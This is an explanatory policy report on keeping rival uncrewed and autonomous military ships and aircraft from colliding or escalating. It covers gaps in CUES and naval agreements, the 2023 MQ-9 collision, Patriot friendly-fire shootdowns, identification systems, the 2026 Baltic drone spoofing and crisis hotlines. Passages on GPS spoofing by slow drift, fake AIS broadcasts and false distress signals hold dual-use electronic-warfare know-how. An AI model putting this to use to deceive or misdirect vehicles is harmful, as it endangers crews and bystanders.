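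In 2014, the United States, China and other Pacific states adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which is not legally binding. The code gives captains a list of English terms and coloured flares for signalling, and advises them not to shine lights on a ship's bridge or into a cockpit, or to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another country's vessel. "If you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble," an official said in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*. Also in 2014, the United States and China signed a memorandum on encounters in the air and at sea, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. CNAS noted in 2021 that incidents had continued.

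These texts fit uncrewed vessels badly, partly because of how "warship" is defined. The usual legal definition, given in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), requires a commissioned officer in command and a ship "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A government could argue that operators ashore are the crew of a remotely piloted boat, but this is harder to argue for a boat that steers itself. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, finds that CUES and the 2014 memorandum both leave uncrewed vessels out of their definitions. General duties such as avoiding collisions still apply, but the detailed list of actions to avoid near a warship may not.

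The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, points out that it offers no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors, interfering with its systems or jamming its control link. If a camera fails, a crew can look out of the window, but an autonomous boat may have no other way to see. The US-Russian rules cover some of these cases, since they prohibit deliberate interference with communications and the use of lasers that damage equipment. But a laser that only dazzles a camera for a minute might not count as damaging it.

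An uncrewed vessel may also lack the equipment to answer radio calls on the usual frequencies. Relaying a call to an operator ashore delays the reply, and jamming may block the relay. The 1989 agreement assumes that aircraft have crews, since it instructs "aircrews" to listen on two emergency frequencies whenever they see the other side's aircraft. A language model could now answer the call in English, Russian or Chinese. But this would make the encounter safer only if the vessel then acted as the answer stated, so engineers would have to connect the model to the steering and test both together.

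The memorandum also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. If uncrewed vessels fall outside its definition of military vessels, a drone boat drifting with a dead engine may not have this protection. The other side would also have a strong incentive to seize it, since it holds the owner's software and has no crew to resist.

The ordinary collision regulations, on which all these agreements rely, also need revision. They specify lights, shapes and sound signals for crewed ships, and require a lookout by sight and hearing. Shugart wants them to state the duties of remote operators and what happens to the master's role when no master is aboard.

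The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a separate code for autonomous ships. The timetable it set in 2025 called for a voluntary version in May 2026 and a binding one in force from 2032. The code is meant for cargo ships, and the safety convention behind it exempts warships, so it would not bind navies. It may still influence them, because the naval agreements borrow heavily from civilian rules and it would be simpler for a drone boat to use the same signals with a tanker as with a frigate.

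### The collision over the Black Sea

On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, an unarmed surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* places the drone about 75 miles southwest of Crimea and says the encounter reportedly lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The fighters repeatedly dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller, according to the U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). C4ISRNET's *Downing of MQ-9 Reaper is latest US drone lost in contested zone* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the damaged drone was "unflyable, uncontrollable, so we brought it down".

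Russia denied touching the US drone. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reports Russia's claim that the drone crashed after "abrupt maneuvering". Russia also said the drone had entered an airspace zone it had announced for its war in Ukraine.

Shugart argues that the Russian fighters' behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the MQ-9 had carried a crew, but that agreement did not protect the drone. The 1989 agreement did, because it covers any military aircraft, but it did not prohibit what the pilots did. It restricts dumping fuel and flying close only in areas that the two governments have designated for special precautions.

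The gap affected how the United States could complain. A State Department spokesman spoke of a "brazen violation of international law" but did not say which law. Just Security's analysis relies on a general duty to fly with "due regard" for other aircraft, and concludes that Russia almost certainly broke that duty and may also have used force unlawfully. That conclusion is reasonable, but it takes a long legal argument to reach. A US commander complaining about a crewed aircraft could have cited a specific rule and put the case on the agenda of the next naval review.

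A rule that covered drones would probably have made the Russian pilots somewhat more careful before the collision without ending the interference. Just Security argues that the pilots wanted to drive the MQ-9 away, not bring it down. If so, the collision was an accident that resulted from deliberate harassment, which is what the 1972 rules were written to prevent. The pilots also had their own reason to keep their distance, since the American commander said both aircraft had nearly crashed. But Russia was at war and had a strong motive to disrupt surveillance near Crimea.

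The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that states may take greater risks around uncrewed aircraft than around crewed ones. A single collision cannot establish that, but it fits the moral hazard that Lin-Greenberg described. If the suggestion is right, excluding drones from the rules is a more serious problem, because rivals are most tempted to harass the aircraft with the least protection.

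The incident shows how crews may treat an uncrewed aircraft, but not how an autonomous aircraft would respond. People flew the MQ-9 by remote control, and the pilots of the Su-27s made all the dangerous choices. An autonomous aircraft with a rule to dodge might have swerved into the second fighter. An armed one with a rule to treat any collision as an attack might have fired on the crewed Su-27s.

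### Rules written for machines

In the 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around a rival's forces. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and be able to ask each other about a machine's behaviour, perhaps through a hotline. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for measures between China and the United States, including on military AI.

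The main attraction of an agreement on encounters is that rivals could check much of each other's compliance from outside. No navy will show another its source code, but radar can measure how close a boat came and how sharply it turned. The rules therefore have to concern behaviour, such as staying 500 metres from a rival's ships unless both sides agree otherwise. A ban on programming boats to be aggressive would not work, because rivals could not check it.

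Horowitz and Scharre also look to prize law, which from the twelfth century regulated how ships attacked and captured one another in wartime. Captains were out of touch with their governments for long periods, so the rules had to specify in advance which ships they could attack, how to identify themselves and what to do with a captured crew. An autonomous vessel out of radio contact is in a similar position. But in the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that relies on hiding would face a similar danger if the rules required it to announce itself.

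A government could also act alone by declaring that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that one will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. If every state adopted the policy and every machine followed it, no machine would start an exchange of fire.

This would improve on B's rule in the disputed strip, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an attack. B's programmers counted jamming as an attack, so they could have truthfully described their drone as a machine that never shoots first. Fuel dumping and ramming, as happened over the Black Sea, raise the same question. An agreement would need a list of acts that do not justify firing, and jamming should probably be on it.

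Firing back also does little to end an exchange that started by accident. In the earlier model, two machines that return exactly the force they receive keep the exchange going at the same level until people intervene or ammunition runs out. A safer declaration would commit a force to a response smaller than the attack, or to a single response followed by withdrawal.

Shugart describes three routes by which the United States could close the gaps in the existing texts. The quickest is to declare unilaterally that it will apply CUES, the memorandum and the supplement to uncrewed craft, preferably together with like-minded countries. This needs no Chinese consent and might put pressure on China to follow. It could also make China more suspicious, because the United States would be choosing the terms. An American promise would not restrain a Chinese captain who wanted to jam an American boat.

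The next route is a minimal amendment, in which China and the United States would add a few words extending their current agreements to uncrewed craft, then promise to follow civilian guidance as far as practicable until the international rules are updated. This looks the most promising of the three routes because both governments have already accepted the underlying rules. However, sensors and control links would remain unprotected unless the list of forbidden acts also changed. An amendment worth negotiating would therefore also copy the US-Russian language on equipment and communications.

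The most ambitious option is a fuller agreement that could ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, establish signals to show that a machine is out of control, and define areas where uncrewed craft would go unarmed. Each addition makes the agreement more useful but harder to reach. Shugart warns that negotiations can erode trust instead of building it, and that even good rules may have little effect in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might choose uncrewed systems because they are willing to lose them.

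In May 2024, more than three years after Horowitz and Scharre's proposal, Shugart found that neither of the 2014 texts yet covered uncrewed ships.

### Areas closed to autonomous or armed machines

Horowitz and Scharre suggest keeping autonomous systems out of demilitarized zones, airliner routes and places where territorial claims overlap, which would prevent encounters there. They also acknowledge that the areas most likely to produce a crisis are the ones where governments disagree about ownership. A government that withdraws its drones from a disputed strip may seem to be giving up its claim. The idea therefore works best where both sides already admit that a dispute exists and have some military arrangements in place, but those areas are probably not the ones that need it most.

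Shugart proposes a less restrictive version, in which uncrewed craft could stay in the area to show each side's presence but could not carry weapons there. He doubts that the United States and China would agree on permanent areas, and suggests that either or both could announce temporary ones when tension rises. In the encounter between A and B, this would have prevented the warning burst and everything after it, leaving only a jammed drone and an angry phone call. But a rival cannot easily tell from a distance whether a drone is armed. Commanders would also be least willing to disarm their craft when tension is high, which is when a temporary ban would apply.

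Zones that one side declares alone can make confrontations more likely. Russia justified its intercept of the MQ-9 partly by the airspace zone it had announced over the Black Sea. According to an analysis in Just Security, the United States accepts that a state at war may restrict the immediate area of its naval operations, but the drone was probably not in such an area. When only one side recognises a zone, its forces have a reason to confront anyone who enters, and the other side has a reason to enter anyway.

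The 1989 agreement partly avoids the objection about territory. It allows either government to propose a "Special Caution Area", which the other may accept or refuse, and either can later end the arrangement. Forces inside the area must keep in communication and must not hamper each other in ways that could cause harm. Neither side has to leave, and the agreement preserves both sides' existing rights of navigation and overflight, so a government could accept such an area without giving up its claim. A and B could designate their whole strip as a Special Caution Area and agree on wider distances, unarmed drones or a ban on jamming there. Their machines would still have to recognise each other and stay in contact inside it.

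## How machines identify and avoid one another

To avoid each other, two machines must each detect the other, identify it and work out where it is heading. They must then divide the space between them and steer accordingly. Airliners and delivery drones do this well, largely because their owners want everyone nearby to see them. Rival armed forces hide their positions, keep their codes secret and send false signals. Much of the civilian technology therefore fails between them, and some of it fails even between allies.

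### Fifty seconds to react

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at a combined 200 metres a second and detect each other when they are 10 kilometres apart. They will meet 50 seconds later (10,000 / 200).

The manoeuvre takes much of that time. If one drone accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared, about a third of gravity, then after t seconds it is roughly ½ × 3 × t² metres off its old line. It needs about 18 seconds to pass 500 metres clear, which leaves 32 seconds to confirm that the radar contact is real, identify it and choose a direction. If both drones turn away from each other, each has to move only 250 metres, which takes about 13 seconds, but if both swerve towards the same side, the gap between them barely widens.

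Ten kilometres is also an optimistic detection range, because small drones are hard to pick out on radar. If the two aircraft detect each other only at 3 kilometres, they have 15 seconds to avoid each other, which is less than one drone acting alone needs to get 500 metres clear.

An officer on shore can do little in 32 seconds, especially over a slow or jammed link, so engineers have to program the rules for an encounter into the machine before it leaves. Boats often have more time. Two boats closing at a combined 20 metres a second, or about 40 knots, take more than eight minutes to cover the same distance, enough for a person to take part if the link works.

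### Identification codes and the Patriot shootdowns

Armed forces recognise their own aircraft with a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends a signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Some modes use a simple code that anyone could copy, but in the encrypted modes a transponder needs the right secret key to give a valid reply.

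A valid answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much less informative. A silent aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment or a friend with a broken transponder. Mode 5, the newer encrypted version, has the same limit. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described it as a way to identify friendly craft that carry a transponder, and expected other techniques to help identify enemies and neutrals later.

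During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first loss. A battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight towards it. The battery had misidentified an RAF Tornado that had just begun its descent to land. It sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

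Several safeguards had failed together. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. Its encrypted mode had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started. All the allied aircraft in Iraq also used a simple unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers reached headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

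On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). This time the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

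Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compares those engagements with about 41,000 allied flights. It found that the encrypted IFF mode of the time "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

When most traffic is friendly, failure to answer an identification query is weak evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 per cent of those 41,000 flights failed to answer a Patriot battery's query. That would be 410 friendly flights, compared with nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection, so about 98 per cent of silent contacts would be friendly. A battery also considers speed and flight path, which normally distinguish a missile from an aircraft, but the Tornado's descent happened to fit the missile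 pattern.

The Tornado was shot down even though people made the decision to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the soldiers had followed their rules. Hawley traces the problem to choices made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this, and crews learned a culture of "trusting the system without question". Human approval adds little protection when the operator has one minute to decide, no other information and instructions to believe the computer.

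The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. That would probably help in a war like the one in Iraq, with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. But the board acknowledged that the system's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, when operators would have less time for each decision.

The Patriot's software combined a suspicious flight path with a missing reply and classified the result as an attack. B's drone over the disputed strip treated a lost link and an approaching aircraft in much the same way. Rivals lack even the codes, headquarters and common plan that the Patriot crews shared with the aircraft they hit, so neither side should program a machine to treat silence as hostile.

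### Position broadcasts

Civilian ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position without being queried. Most large ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while the ship is moving. Other ships can usually receive the signal from about 20 nautical miles away, and satellites can also receive it. The aviation equivalent is Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft works out its own position, normally from satellite navigation, and broadcasts it about once a second along with its height, speed and identity.

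These broadcasts cover several of the steps at once. They reveal the sender's presence, identity and course, which software can use to calculate how close the sender and receiver will pass. The equipment is also cheap because it uses a radio instead of a radar.

Ordinary AIS and ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them or whether the reported position is true. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while harbour webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. An autonomous boat that relied on AIS alone could have manoeuvred against ships that were not there. A cautious designer would have the boat check each broadcast against radar or a camera before doing anything a rival might notice.

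### Booking airspace in advance

Delivery drones avoid most conflicts before they take off. Each operator's computer describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time, and shares them with the other operators' computers. Two bookings conflict only if they overlap in place, height and time all at once. In this invented example, both drones want to fly along the same street:

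| | Stretch of street | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1, already booked | 0 to 2 km | 40 to 70 m | 10:00 to 10:06 |
| Flight 2, requested | 1 to 3 km | 60 to 90 m | 10:04 to 10:09 |
| Overlap | 1 to 2 km | 60 to 70 m | 10:04 to 10:06 |

The blocks overlap in every column, so the system rejects Flight 2. Its operator can resolve the conflict by starting after 10:06 or flying between 75 and 105 metres. Flight 1 does not have to change, and neither drone needs to detect the other in the air.

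Drone operators already share airspace on a fair scale. The delivery company Flytrex reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with other operators' flights, in a press release titled *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026). But the American regulation meant to make long-distance drone flights routine was still a proposal in August 2026, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026).

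Bookings protect only those who make them and keep to them. A helicopter on a rescue flight may have no booking, and a strong wind can carry a drone out of its block. This helps explain why the industry disagrees about how much to rely on advance planning. In Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*, the drone company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differ on whether to settle conflicts before or during flight. The company Skypuzzler is building what it calls a "digital air traffic controller" to settle conflicts in flight, and argues in Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* that denser traffic will need one.

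Armed forces also reserve airspace for their own aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for aircraft returning past Patriot batteries. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's return procedures did not account for the batteries' positions. It also found that the aircraft followed the published speeds and heights, although Government Executive reported early on that it had missed a zone reserved for friendly aircraft.

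Rivals will not send each other their flight plans, since the times and places would help the other side plan an ambush. They could still agree on a much coarser schedule, with one side's drones patrolling the disputed strip on odd dates and the other's on even ones. This would reveal only a pattern that both sides could soon work out from radar. Neither would have to stop patrolling or accept the other's claim. The arrangement would not stop a drone from straying in on the wrong day, but that drone would stand out, and the other side would not need to have an armed machine waiting for it.

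### Last-minute avoidance

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a final protection if planning fails. It sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the distance to each from how long the reply takes. Dividing that distance by the closing speed gives a rough time to collision. When this falls to a set threshold, usually between 15 and 35 seconds, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend.

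The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. If each chose at random, they would choose the same direction half the time. The first system to choose therefore sends a message that rules out that direction for the other. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses. This rule is arbitrary, but it resolves the conflict without further negotiation because every system follows it.

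In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, although both carried a working collision-avoidance system, TCAS. TCAS issued a command to climb to the Russian crew and a command to descend to the cargo crew. An air traffic controller, unaware of these commands, had just told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Pilots are now instructed to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. A naval officer who takes over an autonomous boat seconds before a possible collision could cause the same kind of accident by steering against a manoeuvre that the boats had already coordinated.

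Engineers are adapting this type of system for drones. AIN's *Ciconia Demonstrates Lightweight Coordination & Collision Avoidance System* (2026) describes the company Ciconia's demonstration of one that works without satellite or mobile-phone links. A picture from the demonstration shows a drone and a helicopter avoiding each other. Not relying on outside networks would be useful over a disputed sea, but the two aircraft would have to carry compatible equipment and exchange truthful messages, which allies can arrange much more easily than enemies.

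### What changes between enemies

Broadcasting a position helps an enemy target the sender. Operators of submarines, strike aircraft and most surveillance drones will not accept this risk, and navies often switch off AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. But a drone that patrols a border to show its owner's presence gives away little by broadcasting, because the rival already has it on radar. Two governments could agree that such drones start a short-range broadcast once they come within, say, 10 kilometres of the other side's forces. This would give machines with poor sensors some warning while revealing almost nothing new to the rival.

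Secret identification codes are useless between enemies, because a rival with the key could pose as a friend and fly past the defences. An open code meaning "uncrewed military aircraft" would avoid that problem, but anyone could copy it. A machine might reasonably use such a code to decide how widely to pass another aircraft, but it should not judge the aircraft harmless on the code alone.

If A's drones turn away from every AIS or ADS-B contact, B can steer them by broadcasting signals for a row of nonexistent ships or aircraft. The drones can guard against this by turning only for contacts that their own sensors confirm, but at short range they may not have time to check.

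Coordination by radio, as in TCAS, fails when either side jams the link. Rival machines could instead follow a fixed convention, which needs no link. For example, the ordinary rules of the air and of the sea require two craft that meet head-on to each turn right, which moves them away from each other. Each side could check on radar that the other had followed the rule. The convention works less well when the craft meet at an angle, because one normally has to give way while the other holds its course, and each side's software may judge the angle differently.

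An opponent may also bully a machine that always gives way. A's captain could drive B's boats out of the strip by steering at them. B can make this less tempting by programming its boats to turn only as far as safety requires and then return to their course, so that each charge gains A only a minute or so. B's boats still must not hold their course to show resolve, because A's captain may be doing the same and the vessels could collide.

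Countermeasures against drones can disable equipment that bystanders use to stay apart. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reports that jamming a drone can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Under a November 2026 agreement between five US departments, the Federal Aviation Administration will review proposed systems for this danger and can close airspace if necessary, but two rival navies in the same strait have no comparable authority over them.

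### Spoofed drones over the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones aimed at Russian ports and refineries repeatedly ended up in Finland and the Baltic states, all of them NATO members. Lithuania and Ukraine blame Russian spoofing. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, explains how spoofing differs from jamming. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals with noise, so a drone's receiver can no longer fix its position. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a stronger, false one, so the receiver calculates the wrong position and the drone flies in the wrong direction. In May, Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. Their signals reach up to 450 kilometres.

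If a false signal makes a drone's position appear to jump five kilometres in a second, its software can reject the reading as impossible. A slow deception is harder to detect. If the signal shifts the apparent position sideways by two metres every second, the drone keeps correcting an error that does not exist, and after an hour it is more than seven kilometres off course. Detecting this requires a separate source of information, such as good motion sensors or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map.

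Spoofing a drone's position reading can defeat several kinds of deconfliction at once because they all depend on it. The drone may cross a border its software should stop it from crossing, leave the airspace its owner booked and broadcast a false location to everyone nearby. TCAS is less vulnerable because it calculates distance from the timing of replies and uses altitude based on air pressure.

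The first drone crashed in Lithuania on March 23, and two days later others crashed in Latvia and into the chimney of a power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), published by OSW, a research institute funded by the Polish government, identifies them as Ukrainian and gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. The drones had flown in from Russia, so their direction of arrival pointed to the wrong country, and RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones breach Baltic airspace, one hits energy facility* (2026) called them Russian on the morning of March 25.

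On May 7, two drones flew 40 kilometres into Latvia and damaged four empty oil tanks, but nobody was hurt. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people below. The defence minister then reversed that position, saying "Drones must be shot down", and resigned days after the strike.

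NATO aircraft have begun shooting down drones over the Baltic states. A Romanian F-16 shot one down over Estonia on May 19, and NATO fighters shot down another over Latvia on June 8 (Zavadska, 2026, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*). In August, NATO jets shot down a drone over Latvia while the authorities were still trying to establish its origin (AFP, *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*). The incursions continued in November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). That night, NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*).

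Investigators can often tell from wreckage who built a drone, but less easily whether it malfunctioned, followed a false signal or flew where its owner sent it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), which counts incidents since January 2025, includes drones identified as Russian or Ukrainian and others that came from Belarus. Meduza's *Last week, Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* (2026) quotes a Latvian general who left open whether drones that strayed in March did so by themselves or because of electronic warfare.

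Even if Russian spoofing caused a crash, Russia may not have chosen where the drone came down. A transmitter that protects a port by leading drones away from it could send some into Estonia as a side effect. Ukraine's foreign minister said Ukraine has intelligence that Russia redirected drones on purpose to stir up tension (Kyiv Independent, *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says*, 2026). That may well be true, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage that Ukrainian weapons did to friendly countries. The growing number of transmitters supports the claim that Russia spoofs on a large scale, but it is little evidence of whether anyone in Russia chose a Latvian oil depot as a target.

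The confusion was also useful to Russia. Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic's opening the skies* describes how Russian outlets spread the story that the three Baltic states had deliberately opened their airspace for Ukrainian attacks, which all three deny.

The crashes have not led to fighting, largely because Ukraine and the Baltic states are on the same side, so Latvia had little reason to suspect Ukraine of attacking it. Kyiv also apologised after drones crashed in Finland (Kyiv Independent, 2026). If the drone had belonged to an enemy, an explosion at a fuel depot would have looked like an attack, and a claim that somebody else had taken over the drone's navigation would have sounded like an excuse.

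People also decided each time whether to shoot. On September 1, radar operators saw about a dozen drones near the Estonian border, one of them heading for the city of Narva. Estonia readied its air defences and Turkish fighters took off, but the drone turned back towards Russia without crossing (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). An automatic defence with a rule to fire at any drone on course for a city might have shot into Russian airspace at a drone that was about to turn back. But a drone that does not turn back can kill people in Narva within minutes. Path and speed alone do not show in time which drones will turn back, so no setting of the rule avoids both firing needlessly and firing too late.

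### Signals of autonomy and loss of control

Horowitz and Scharre suggest in the 2021 CNAS paper that militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. They compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. They acknowledge that software, unlike missiles, can't be seen, so an observer can't confirm by looking that a marked system is autonomous.

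A rival would have good reasons to doubt a label identifying a boat as autonomous or remotely piloted. A government could label an armed boat autonomous to frighten others away, or label a self-steering boat remotely piloted to suggest that a cautious officer was watching. An accurate label may also become wrong within hours, since the same boat can switch between modes. Horowitz and Scharre add that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation of their own systems, and that a signal rivals trust but misread could be as dangerous as no signal.

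Markings would be more useful if they showed things that another ship's captain needs to know and can often check, such as that nobody is aboard. No navy would gain by falsely marking a crewed ship as uncrewed, because people are more willing to shoot at a drone. The mark would therefore be believable, but owners might prefer not to use it for the same reason. Markings could also show whether the machine answers radio calls and how much distance it keeps. If a boat announces that it will stay at least 500 metres away and does so through fifty encounters, other captains would have some reason to trust it, whatever its level of autonomy.

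Shugart's idea of a signal for a machine that is out of its owner's control has civilian precedents. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, one above the other. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link can switch its transponder to code 7400 to show air traffic controllers that nobody is steering it. Controllers believe the code because an operator would gain nothing by sending it falsely and could lose its licence.

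In a crisis, one side could gain by sending a false distress signal. B could fly a drone over A's naval base to take photographs while the drone broadcast that it had lost control. A would have to choose between tolerating the flight and shooting down a machine that might really be in distress. After one such trick, A would probably ignore later signals.

B can make the signal more believable by tying it to behaviour that A can watch and that would spoil a mission. A drone that signals a lost link could climb to an agreed height, turn for home by the shortest route and hold a steady speed. A spy drone that did this would have to give up its target. In the disputed strip, A would also have its own evidence, because it had just jammed the link. If B's drone had responded to the jamming by sending this signal and turning for home, A's drone would have had no warning burst to answer. But A would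 also learn from the signal that its jamming worked and that the drone may be easy to capture, so B's officers may resist using it.

Reliable identification also depends on a machine detecting when its own signal has failed. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder but did not know that theirs had failed. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Similar checks would suit autonomous craft, which could test their links and codes against a friendly station before entering a disputed area.

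A successfully spoofed drone is harder to deal with, because its software registers a normal flight and would keep broadcasting a normal status. Radar operators in the neighbouring country may be the first to notice that it is off course, but they can help only if they reach its owner in time.

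## How a crisis channel is built and protected

A government can warn a rival about its own stray drone only if the rival answers the crisis line and believes the message. The message must reach someone who has the authority to act on it and can tell who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. The line also has to keep working through jamming, cyber attack and physical damage, all of which become more likely in a crisis. Most experience with such lines comes from those that governments built to prevent nuclear war. Those lines suit leaders who want time to think, but drones may have only 50 seconds between detecting each other and colliding.

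### The Washington-Moscow link

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), Electrospaces' history of the equipment, a tougher Soviet message arrived before the White House had finished its reply, and both leaders resorted to communicating through the media. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and began using it on August 30.

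The link has always carried written messages, although films show it as a red telephone. It began with teleprinters, typewriters connected by wire, which sent 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's offer would have taken about 45 minutes to send. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that leaders on a telephone would have relied too much on rapid translation, while text gave them time to read carefully before replying. In the 1960s, engineers also had no voice encryption that was both strong enough and safe to share with a rival. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates.

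| In service from | How messages travel | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Teleprinter, 66 words a minute | Cable, with a radio backup |
| 1978 | Teleprinter | Two satellite systems, with a cable backup |
| Mid-1980s | Fax as well, 6 to 15 seconds a page | Two satellite systems and cable |
| 2008 | E-mail, almost instant | Two satellite links and fibre-optic cable |

The first cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the radio circuit through Tangier. The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required equipment that could switch promptly to radio if the cable failed. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. When satellites replaced the cable as the main route, each government supplied one of the two satellite circuits. The Soviet Union also built an extra ground station near Lviv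 because severe winter weather threatened the connection.

Operators test the link every hour, with Washington sending on even hours and Moscow on odd ones. They exchange poems, short stories and other texts with no political content. The tests reveal a broken circuit quickly and keep the translators in practice.

These tests did not cover the whole route to the president. When Moscow sent its first message over the hotline in June 1967, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, found that the line ended at the Pentagon, not at the White House as he had expected, and had to order a hasty extension. In the 1963 memorandum, the two governments had promised "prompt delivery" to the head of government, but working machines at each end could not ensure that. A line for drone incidents could fail in the same way if it ended with an officer who could not order a drone to turn back.

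Since 1990 the presidents have also had a secure voice link, mainly for scheduled calls with interpreters present. It uses the same satellites as the hotline, so it is little use as a backup if those satellites fail.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A separate channel can carry routine notices, such as those of missile tests, so that heads of government do not have to read them all. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals to exchange the notices that arms control agreements require. The centres opened in 1988 with a line separate from the hotline. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that the centres moved to secure e-mail in 1995, more than a decade before the hotline did.

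In 2013 the two governments agreed to also use the centres' line to share technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from one country and that the other might mistake for an attack. This is probably the closest precedent for a message about a stray drone. In both cases the receiver does not know whether the rival government intended the harm, and specialists can exchange the useful facts, which are technical, without involving a president.

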